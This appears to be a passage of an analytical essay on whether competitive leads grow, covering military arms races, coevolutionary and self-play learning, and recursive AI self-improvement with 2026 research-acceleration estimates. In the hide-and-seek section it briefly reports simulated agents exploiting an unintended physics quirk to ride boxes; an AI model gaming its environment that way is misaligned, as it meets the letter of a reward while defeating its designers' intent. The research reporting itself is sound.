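The hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the first atomic bombs, could have reopened the gap, but the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955, three years after the first American test in November 1952. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) finds the same pattern for smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and better accuracy. The Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance, and each Soviet achievement pushed the United States to seek a response. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that by 2013 the United States had built 53 percent of the world's warheads and the Soviet Union and Russia 44 percent, a ratio of only 1.2.

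The race ended in rough parity, as the symmetric model predicts, but Richardson's equations don't describe well how the two stockpiles got there. From 1967 to 1990, the American stockpile shrank by almost a third while the Soviet one grew several times over. According to the model, the growing Soviet arsenal should have pushed American numbers up. American planners may have cared more about what their missiles could do than about how many warheads they had. Beyond a certain point, extra warheads also added little to a country's ability to deter an attack.

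### How well reaction explains real arms races

Statistical tests have given the model little support. Researchers usually test whether one country's past spending helps predict its rival's spending, after allowing for the rival's own past spending. *Arms Race Modeling* applied this kind of test to twelve pairs of countries that researchers commonly describe as racing. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent.

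Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some evidence that the two countries' budgets move together in the long run, but not in the way that Richardson's equations require. By contrast, Smith reports that spending by India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 did show signs of a stable process of action and reaction, though this then seems to have broken down around the time both countries went nuclear. Overall, he finds limited evidence of stable Richardson equations anywhere.

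These results don't prove that the countries ignored one another. Two countries may get different amounts of military capability for the same money, and the results also depend on choices such as which exchange rate to use. A country can respond to a rival by changing what it buys, as Germany did when it turned to its army, without a simple change in its total spending. A researcher who can choose among many measures, time lags and control variables can usually find a combination that confirms what they already believed.

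More fundamentally, different causes can produce the same figures. If two countries' military budgets both grow exponentially, the countries may be reacting to each other or to a third country, or each may have an arms industry that lobbies for more spending every year. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas took the last view, arguing that histories of individual weapons show governments following their own priorities, and that action and reaction is a dubious explanation at best.

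The nuclear race is good evidence for his view. Norris lists rivalry between the army, navy and air force as the first cause of the American stockpile's growth, since each wanted its own nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, an army general told Congress that the army alone needed 151,000 warheads, far more than the whole country ever had. An air force commander wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about four times as many as the air force eventually bought. Norris considers these numbers arbitrary, even though officials spoke of deterring the Soviet Union.

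Domestic politics mattered in the naval race too. According to 1914-1918-online, shipbuilders, political parties, newspapers and popular navy leagues in both countries made it hard to cut the building programmes, and some historians now doubt that Germany was ever central to British naval policy. But domestic politics and reaction to a rival can work together, because a foreign threat may determine whether a domestic lobby succeeds. The British public demanded more ships in 1909 because it feared German ones, and each US military service could cite the Soviet threat when it asked for money.

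The share of spending that is a reaction to the rival affects the gap as well as the escalation. In Richardson's model, the follower catches up because it responds to a bigger threat than the leader does. If budgets mostly follow domestic politics, that effect is weak, and the ratio between two rivals depends on how fast each would have grown anyway.

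## Competition between learning agents

In Richardson's model, a country arms because it fears its rival's weapons. A program that learns by playing a game instead uses its rival for practice, and how fast both sides improve depends on how evenly matched they are.

### Self-play and autocurricula

Many game-playing programs use reinforcement learning: they try actions and become more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In self-play, the program's opponent is a current or earlier copy of itself. The opponent improves as the program does, so the two stay roughly matched. TD-Gammon, an early example, learned backgammon this way and could compete with human experts. AlphaZero later used self-play to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

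*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduces the term autocurriculum for a series of challenges that learners create for one another by adapting. The paper gives the example of a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and once the player finds this solution, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player starts placing white stones, the puzzle becomes the game of Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

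Self-play can show how much competition improves both sides. It gives little evidence about whether a small lead would grow, because it keeps the gap between the competitors close to zero by design.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and a random arrangement of walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

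A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders received 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for using the boxes or ramps, but they learned to use them.

| Games played (approximate) | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase, hiders run away |
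| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps far away before building |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the race to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along while holding a box under their feet.

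The time needed to find a counter-strategy varied widely. The hiders countered the ramps after 10 million games, while the seekers needed about 270 million to get past the locked ramps. Finding a counter-strategy didn't always restore the balance. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock every box, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking them all.

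The agents in the standard version needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours of training to learn to lock the ramps away, somewhat more than the rough count in the table. They learned from batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. Batches of 32,000 worked nearly as well per game, but training never succeeded with batches of 16,000 or 8,000.

The experiment is good evidence of escalation but a poor test of divergence. The hiders and seekers shared one neural network, so neither side could pull ahead through a better learning method or more computing power. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, all six stages still appeared, though after more games.

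To test whether hide-and-seek had made the agents more capable in general, the researchers also compared them on five new tasks with untrained agents and with agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting hidden boxes, and they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder more slowly than untrained agents, even though hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily.

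### When the weaker side stops learning

A player learns little from a contest if the result is certain. Suppose each member of a weak population plays five contests against a stronger population, with a 1 percent chance of winning each one. About 95 percent of them lose all five. A slightly better player therefore usually gets the same score as a slightly worse one, so the learning process can't reliably favour the better one. The stronger population has the same problem, since nearly all its members win every time.

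Researchers call this disengagement. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, designed a set of simple "number games" to study such failures. In the simplest, each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its level is the number of ones. The player with the higher level wins. Players belong to two separate populations, and those that win more contests against the other population leave more offspring, with occasional random mutations. A player's level affects selection only through its wins and losses.

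In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) ran a version with two populations of 25 players. Every player started at zero and played five opponents per generation. When mutations were equally likely to produce a one or a zero, both populations reached 100. Mutations alone would have taken them only to about 50, so competition accounts for the rest.

In the next experiment, mutations produced a one 75 percent of the time in one population and 25 percent in the other. At first, competition kept the populations close, and both reached about 50 ones by generation 150. Then every member of the leading population began to beat every member of the other. Because all members of a population now got the same results, selection could not favor any of them, and the leader drifted up to 75 ones while the follower fell back to 25.

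The two populations clearly diverged, with the ratio between them rising from about 1 to 3. But the leader ended up well below the 100 that both populations reached in the even contest, because its opponent no longer pushed it to improve.

A smaller advantage is easier to recover from. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) kept the follower's mutations neutral and varied the leader's. When the leader's mutations produced a 1 75 percent of the time, the populations disengaged twice in a typical run, once for about 25 generations and once for about 250, before chance mutations brought them back within reach. At 90 percent, they disengaged within 50 generations and stayed apart for the rest of the run.

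Unlike a firm that gives up because it expects to lose, the follower in the numbers game keeps changing, but it cannot tell which changes help. Real competitors can often learn from other sources, such as customers, tests or weaker rivals, so they are less likely to get stuck in this way.

### Keeping the contest even

One remedy is to stop rewarding the leader for winning everything. Cartlidge took the idea from parasites, which may die out themselves if they kill all their hosts. He replaced the leading population's usual score with:

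f = 2x/v − x²/v²

Here x is a player's win rate as a fraction of the best win rate in its population, and v is a setting between 0.5 and 1. The score is highest when x equals v. If v is 1, winning more always raises the score. If v is 0.75, the player with the best win rate scores 0.89, the same as one that wins half as often. If v is 0.5, the player with the best win rate scores zero.

With v at 0.75, the populations stayed engaged throughout a typical run even when the leader's mutations favoured ones 90 percent of the time. Changing v after the populations had disengaged had no effect, because every member of the leading population was still winning every contest, so they all had the same score.

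Holding the leader back also slows progress. Cartlidge tested this with a single population whose members played one another, so disengagement wasn't a danger. After 600 generations, the average level was 99.1 with v at 1, 94.8 with v at 0.75 and 75.1 with v at 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest one that still keeps the two sides engaged.

Some advantages are too large for these methods to offset. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge replaced the leading population's best players with its worst, and the trailing population's worst with its best. This kept many unequal contests going for all 1,000 generations. But when the leader's mutations always produced a one and the follower's did so only 20 percent of the time, the contest in an example run still broke down around generation 550.

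A second approach is to vary the opponents. When Cartlidge gave one population random opponents of every strength, the population hovered around a level of 60. Most of these opponents were much too strong or too weak, but a few were close enough to provide some signal. This level was far below the roughly 90 reached against well-matched opponents, but better than the 50 or so that a disengaged population drifted to.

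A third approach is to keep past opponents. The Hall of Fame, a method by Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew, saves the best player of each generation and makes later players compete against the saved ones as well as their current rivals. This makes it harder for a population to lose an old skill undetected. However, as the collection grows, the current rival matters less, and the contest gradually turns into practice against a fixed set of tests.

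### Unequal stakes in nature

Predators and prey are also unequal rivals. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, proposed the life-dinner principle, named after one of Aesop's fables. A rabbit runs faster than a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A rabbit that loses the race leaves no more offspring, while a fox that loses can try again. Natural selection should therefore improve the rabbits' defences more strongly than the foxes' attacks.

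The imbalance can also go the other way. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (2024) weighs the life-dinner principle against the rare-enemy principle. If a predator is rare, most of its prey never meet one, so selection for defences against it is weak, while every predator has to catch prey. The prey may therefore be under less pressure overall, even though they have more to lose in each encounter.

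Fossils offer some support for the life-dinner principle. Cartlidge describes an analysis by the palaeontologist Robert Bakker, who compared the limbs of hoofed animals with those of the predators that chased them over long distances. For much of the last 60 million years, the predators were less well adapted for running than their prey. They may have survived because a predator only needs to catch the slowest members of a herd. The average prey animal can stay ahead for a very long time without ending the contest.

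An arms race in nature escalates only while the extra capability's benefits outweigh its disadvantages, and it can also reverse. Suppose predators grow larger to swallow their prey, and the prey grow larger to avoid this. Large bodies have disadvantages, so eventually one side reaches its limit. If the predators reach their limit first, large bodies no longer help them catch this prey, and selection favours smaller ones. The prey can then shrink too, after which the race may start again. The biologist John Maynard Smith called these cycles "sawtooth" oscillations.

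### Cycles and misleading ratings

In the numbers game, a single level determines who wins. The choices in rock-paper-scissors can't be ranked this way, because each one beats one of the others and loses to the other. Games like this are non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

Male side-blotched lizards play a version of rock-paper-scissors. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated ones and mate with their females. Yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones, which have large territories to watch. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep the yellow ones away. Biologists who followed a population for six years found that the three types rose and fell in turn. Each type does well while it's rare, but as it becomes common, the type that beats it spreads.

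*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) formally defines two extremes, transitive and non-transitive games. A game is transitive if every player has a rating and the result between two players is the difference between their ratings. It is non-transitive if every player's wins against some opponents exactly cancel its losses against others. Most real games fall in between. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi and colleagues proved that a broad class of two-player games can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

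For example, suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If we count each player as drawing against itself, A's average result is 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. If the differences between these averages determined every result, A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1, and A would beat C by 2. Subtracting these predicted margins from the actual ones leaves a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3 points. A has the highest average and C the lowest, yet C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a single best player may not exist in such games, so they aim to build a varied set of strong players.

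Cycles can make a rating rise without any general progress. The Elo system, which comes from chess, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If each new version of a program plays only the previous one and beats it 75 percent of the time, the program's rating rises by 191 points with each version. The third new version is then rated 573 points above the original, which implies that it would beat the original 96 percent of the time. But if the versions moved in a cycle, like going from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, the third new version would play like the original and beat it only half the time.

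Two evenly matched rivals each win about half their games whether they are improving at the same rate or have stopped improving, so a steady win rate can be mistaken for a lack of progress. In hide-and-seek, for example, a change in reward could show which side was gaining, but not how capable either had become.

Researchers can check for real progress by testing new players against old ones. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, argue that the usual method of comparing only the best player from each generation can miss failures in the rest of the population, including disengagement. They propose comparing whole populations, which takes many more contests. With two populations of 25 and 1,000 generations, their method takes 625 million contests, compared with about 1 million for the simplest version of the usual method.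 Saving only every tenth generation cuts the number to about 6 million.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league of opponents to deal with cycles during training. Its main agents played against themselves and saved versions of past players, with more games against those that were hard to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Exploiters didn't need to be strong all-round players, because exposing one weakness gave a main agent something to learn. An exploiter that lost too often to the main agents could practise against their earlier versions first. In 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players.

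### Self-play with language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied these methods to language models, mostly to find out whether competition improves abilities beyond the game itself. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, improved its results by 8.6 percent in mathematics and 8.4 percent in general reasoning.

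Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, gives one model two roles. As the proposer, it writes programming puzzles, and as the solver, it tries to answer them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right, and otherwise gets more reward for harder puzzles. Withholding reward for puzzles that the solver never gets right prevents disengagement in much the same way as Cartlidge's scoring rule. Two models with 7 billion parameters trained only on these programming puzzles, but their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points.

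These gains are much broader than those from hide-and-seek, probably in part because the language models had already learned from a huge amount of text. Self-play may partly have made them better at using that knowledge. Neither method can show whether a lead grows, because the competitors are copies of the same model or roles it plays.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. Each round evolved a new program to compete against all the previous ones, much like the Hall of Fame. Over many rounds, the programs became more robust against opponents in general. When the researchers repeated the process from different starting points, programs from the separate runs came to behave more and more alike, even though they had never competed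 with or copied one another. Having to beat many different opponents seems to have pushed them towards similar solutions.

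## When better AI speeds up AI research

Self-play makes a program better at a task, but people still design the learning method. AI systems now help with that design too. When AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. This could make capability strongly self-reinforcing, because a developer with a better model also gets better help with its research.

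### Good's argument and its gap

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the classic argument in 1965. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

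The third step is reasonable as long as better designs exist. The fourth doesn't follow, because the argument leaves out how long each new design takes. Suppose each machine does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first needs a year to design its successor. If every design is equally hard, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and the whole endless series takes only two years. If each design is twice as hard as the last, every one takes a year. If each is three times as hard, the second takes 1.5 years and the third 2.25, so progress keeps slowing down even though machines do all the work.

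Ideas tend to become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues write that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. They therefore distinguish automating research from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. A laboratory could automate all its research without reaching self-sustaining acceleration.

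### Two feedback loops

Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Higher efficiency affects the speed of further progress in two ways. In the direct loop, past discoveries change how hard the next ones are. They may supply useful tools, or they may have used up the easy ideas. The other loop passes through AI capability: better algorithms give a laboratory more capable models from the same computers, and these models help it find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself when the two loops together have an elasticity above 1:

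a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the speed of algorithmic progress caused directly by 1 percent more efficiency, b is the percentage change in capability from 1 percent more efficiency, and c is the percentage change in the speed of progress from 1 percent more capability. Multiplying b by c gives the indirect effect of efficiency on the speed of progress, through capability.

For example, if a is 0.4, b is 2 and c is 0.2, the total is 0.8, and progress slows down unless other inputs grow. If models become more useful for research and c rises to 0.4, the total is 1.2 and progress speeds up by itself. A modest change in how much models help can therefore move a laboratory from slowing progress to accelerating progress.

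Efficiency gains could accelerate without an equal speedup in all of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A leader could then pull far ahead in these fields while its rivals stayed close in others.

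### What can weaken the loops

Elasticities can fall when AI makes one part of research abundant while another remains scarce. Human labour is one possible bottleneck. If AI did 80 percent of a project instantly but people still had to do the other 20 percent at their old pace, the project would go only five times as fast. That 20 percent might be research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing.

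AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, have also tended to stop finding improvements sooner than people do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says agents outperform humans on research problems when budgets are small but underperform them when budgets are large. If this stops being true across AI research as a whole, METR would consider AI research automated by many definitions.

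Experiments require computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A laboratory with ten times as many good ideas but the same computers might have to leave most of the ideas untested. Economists don't yet know how far extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive.

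Some new algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 adds nothing. A laboratory in this position would gain nothing from better algorithms until it had more computing power.

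Data could be a bottleneck too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. The experiment covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. If large models follow the same pattern, AI has to get good at finding or producing data, as well as improving the program that learns from it.

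These limits may make a growth spurt temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55. No improvement to that process alone could cut the total below 50, so the spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

### Where the threshold lies

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold by rearranging the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, or how much a 1 percent increase in research effort raises efficiency once the direct loop has had its effect. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

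The second factor is how much capability increases with efficiency. Data from past models suggest that 1 percent more efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points. The third is how much research effort increases with capability. For acceleration to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per ECI point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed this threshold if the newer model made the company's research at least 15 percent more productive than the older one did.

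They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. An average of 15 percent would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

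The staff probably overestimated their gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. Labour is also just one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity. However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

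The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite estimates ranging from 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale to tenfold for all stages of training. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold would be about 18 percent at the 2.5-fold rate and about 7 percent at the tenfold rate. A 9 percent gain would already be enough to pass the lower threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

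An earlier report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by Forethought in 2025, is consistent with this account. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, the historical record of software and AI algorithms suggests that the direct loop alone is too weak to sustain acceleration, so the outcome depends on how much AI adds. Eth and Davidson used an explicit formula for how human researchers, AI and computing power combine. Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula because nobody yet understands the differences between human and AI abilities well enough to know what form it should take. Their approach needs only an estimate of how strongly research responds overall to better models, but that is the number with the least evidence behind it.

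### What the threshold means for a lead

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, three months apart, and neither learns from the other. If efficiency triples every year, the leader is about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower, and that ratio stays constant as long as the pace is steady. Above the threshold, the pace rises, so the ratio grows even though the leader is still only three months ahead.

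The table shows how long the total elasticity would have to stay above 1 for this to matter, assuming that efficiency initially triples each year and all other inputs are fixed.

| Total elasticity | Time until the ratio is 2 | Leader's efficiency gain by then | Time until the ratio is 10 | Leader's efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 34 months | 145-fold | 49 months | 140,000-fold |
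| 1.5 | 15 months | 9-fold | 20 months | 250-fold |
| 2 | 8 months | 3.6-fold | 11 months | 33-fold |

If the two laboratories train with the same computing power, a ratio of 1.3 corresponds to less than two ECI points. A ratio of 10 corresponds to about 15 points, nearly the whole distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Models that far apart in capability would then be separated by three months instead of more than a year.

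An elasticity just above the threshold does little for the leader. At 1.2, efficiency would have to rise 140,000-fold before the ratio reached 10, and a bottleneck could easily appear before then. The elasticity also matters much more than the size of the lead. At 1.5, doubling the lead from three months to six makes the ratio reach 10 only about six weeks sooner, because most of the time is spent waiting for growth to speed up.

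A short spurt widens the gap only temporarily. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 until the ratio reaches 2, then drops to 0.5 for both laboratories because they hit the same bottleneck. Within a year the ratio is back to about 1.4.

Below the threshold, the ratio shrinks if other inputs stop growing. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress slows within a year from tripling annually to doubling, and the ratio between laboratories three months apart falls from 1.34 to 1.20. But other inputs have kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories has doubled or tripled each year, while the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. This growth can keep both the pace of progress and the ratio steady as long as funding for it continues.

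Feedback can also speed up progress without being self-sustaining. Suppose every 1 percent of progress from outside inputs produces a further 0.5 percent through better AI, which produces another 0.25 percent, and so on. The total is 2 percent, so AI doubles the pace of progress but doesn't make it rise indefinitely. If both laboratories eventually get the same boost, the ratio that corresponds to a three-month lead rises from 1.3 to 1.7 and then stops growing.

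This assumes that each laboratory relies on its own models for research. If the follower can rent the leader's best model, it gets much of the same help. A leader can prevent this by keeping its strongest models for internal use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that even small gaps in technical skill between developers could then turn into large gaps in what they can do.

### The evidence from 2026

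Using its own data, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80 percent of the company's code (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Research output doesn't rise in proportion to code, but Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that researchers became more than twice as productive.

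The June report also included a test of judgement, which may be the hardest part of research to automate. Cunningham and colleagues say that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. This suggests that labour is becoming less of a bottleneck.

AI can already make discoveries when a computer can score the results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models proposed changes to training methods, and an automated system ran the experiments and returned the results. On one problem in the later stages of training, this process found a method that scored 69.4 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for a standard one. Models have done less well on everyday work, which is less clearly defined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six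 models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The sharpest change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's internal figures and proposed that developers use this measure to set shared safety standards. METR researchers then fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. At these rates, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

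AI-assisted research is only one possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could have produced the same curve with ordinary human effort by fixing the problem, applying the saved-up research and then using much more computing power. The factor of seven is also large partly because the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training.

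Those later stages include reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a break that doesn't appear in the ECI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast capability is growing.

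METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Over 11 weeks, METR researchers examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

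The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Even so, the result surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

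A doubling would not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because feedback at half the necessary strength could eventually produce one. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 report, reaches a similar view by dividing the loop into stages. He now thinks that better models add much more research labour than he had believed, and that the doubling rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which more labour is nearly useless without more computing power. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and he concludes that whether acceleration sustains itself "still could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster.

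The pace of AI progress over the next few years should help show whether acceleration is self-sustaining, which would make the pace keep rising, or comes from a single new technique, which would raise it once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the record so far looks more like a series of one-time increases. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Both companies' scores rose in roughly straight lines before and after the change, so Anthropic may have made the same advance later. Epoch AI also dates the earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. It found the acceleration in three of the four capability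 measures it examined. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

METR had access to internal data that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to take its 80 percent estimate seriously. But METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when Anthropic's scores began to rise faster, so both accounts may be partly right. Either way, faster research has not yet made the first leader's advantage permanent. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 put it ahead of its rivals, but Anthropic's later speed-up allowed it to take the lead.

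## When a lead brings in more income, use and hardware

A lead can also grow without AI doing any research. A company with a better product sells more of it, learns from its customers and spends the income on further improvement. Leading companies in most industries have these advantages but rarely take the whole market, so a lead in AI would have to reinforce itself more strongly than usual to become overwhelming.

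### From customers to computing power

Economists use the term "learning by doing" for improvement that comes from making or using a product. When a model fails at a customer's task, its developer may discover a weakness that its own tests missed, and may gain data for training the next model. A developer with more customers gets more of this information. A better model also earns more, and its developer can reinvest the income in computing power to train a successor and serve more customers.

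Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's computing power grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year. We can't tell from these figures which caused the other. But suppose income rises in proportion to computing power, and a company buys new computing power in proportion to its income. The elasticity is then 1, so the ratio between two such companies would stay the same.

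Fixed costs can push the elasticity above 1. Suppose a leader earns 100 a year and a follower 90, and each has to spend 80 a year on training a competitive model. The leader has 20 left over and the follower 10, so an income lead of 11 percent gives the leader twice as much to invest. If every unit invested adds half a unit to yearly income, the ratio of their incomes rises from 1.11 to 1.16 in a year. It eventually levels off at 2, because a cost of 80 matters less as both companies grow. But if training always costs 80 percent of the leader's income, the cost exceeds the follower's entire income after three years. The follower then has to find outside investors or drop out.

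A larger income also lets a company outbid others for hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that revenue and funding were letting OpenAI and Anthropic increase their computing power faster than the world's total supply was growing. This can't continue forever, because a company with 12 percent of the supply would hold all of it after increasing its share about eightfold.

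### Why an income lead can disappear

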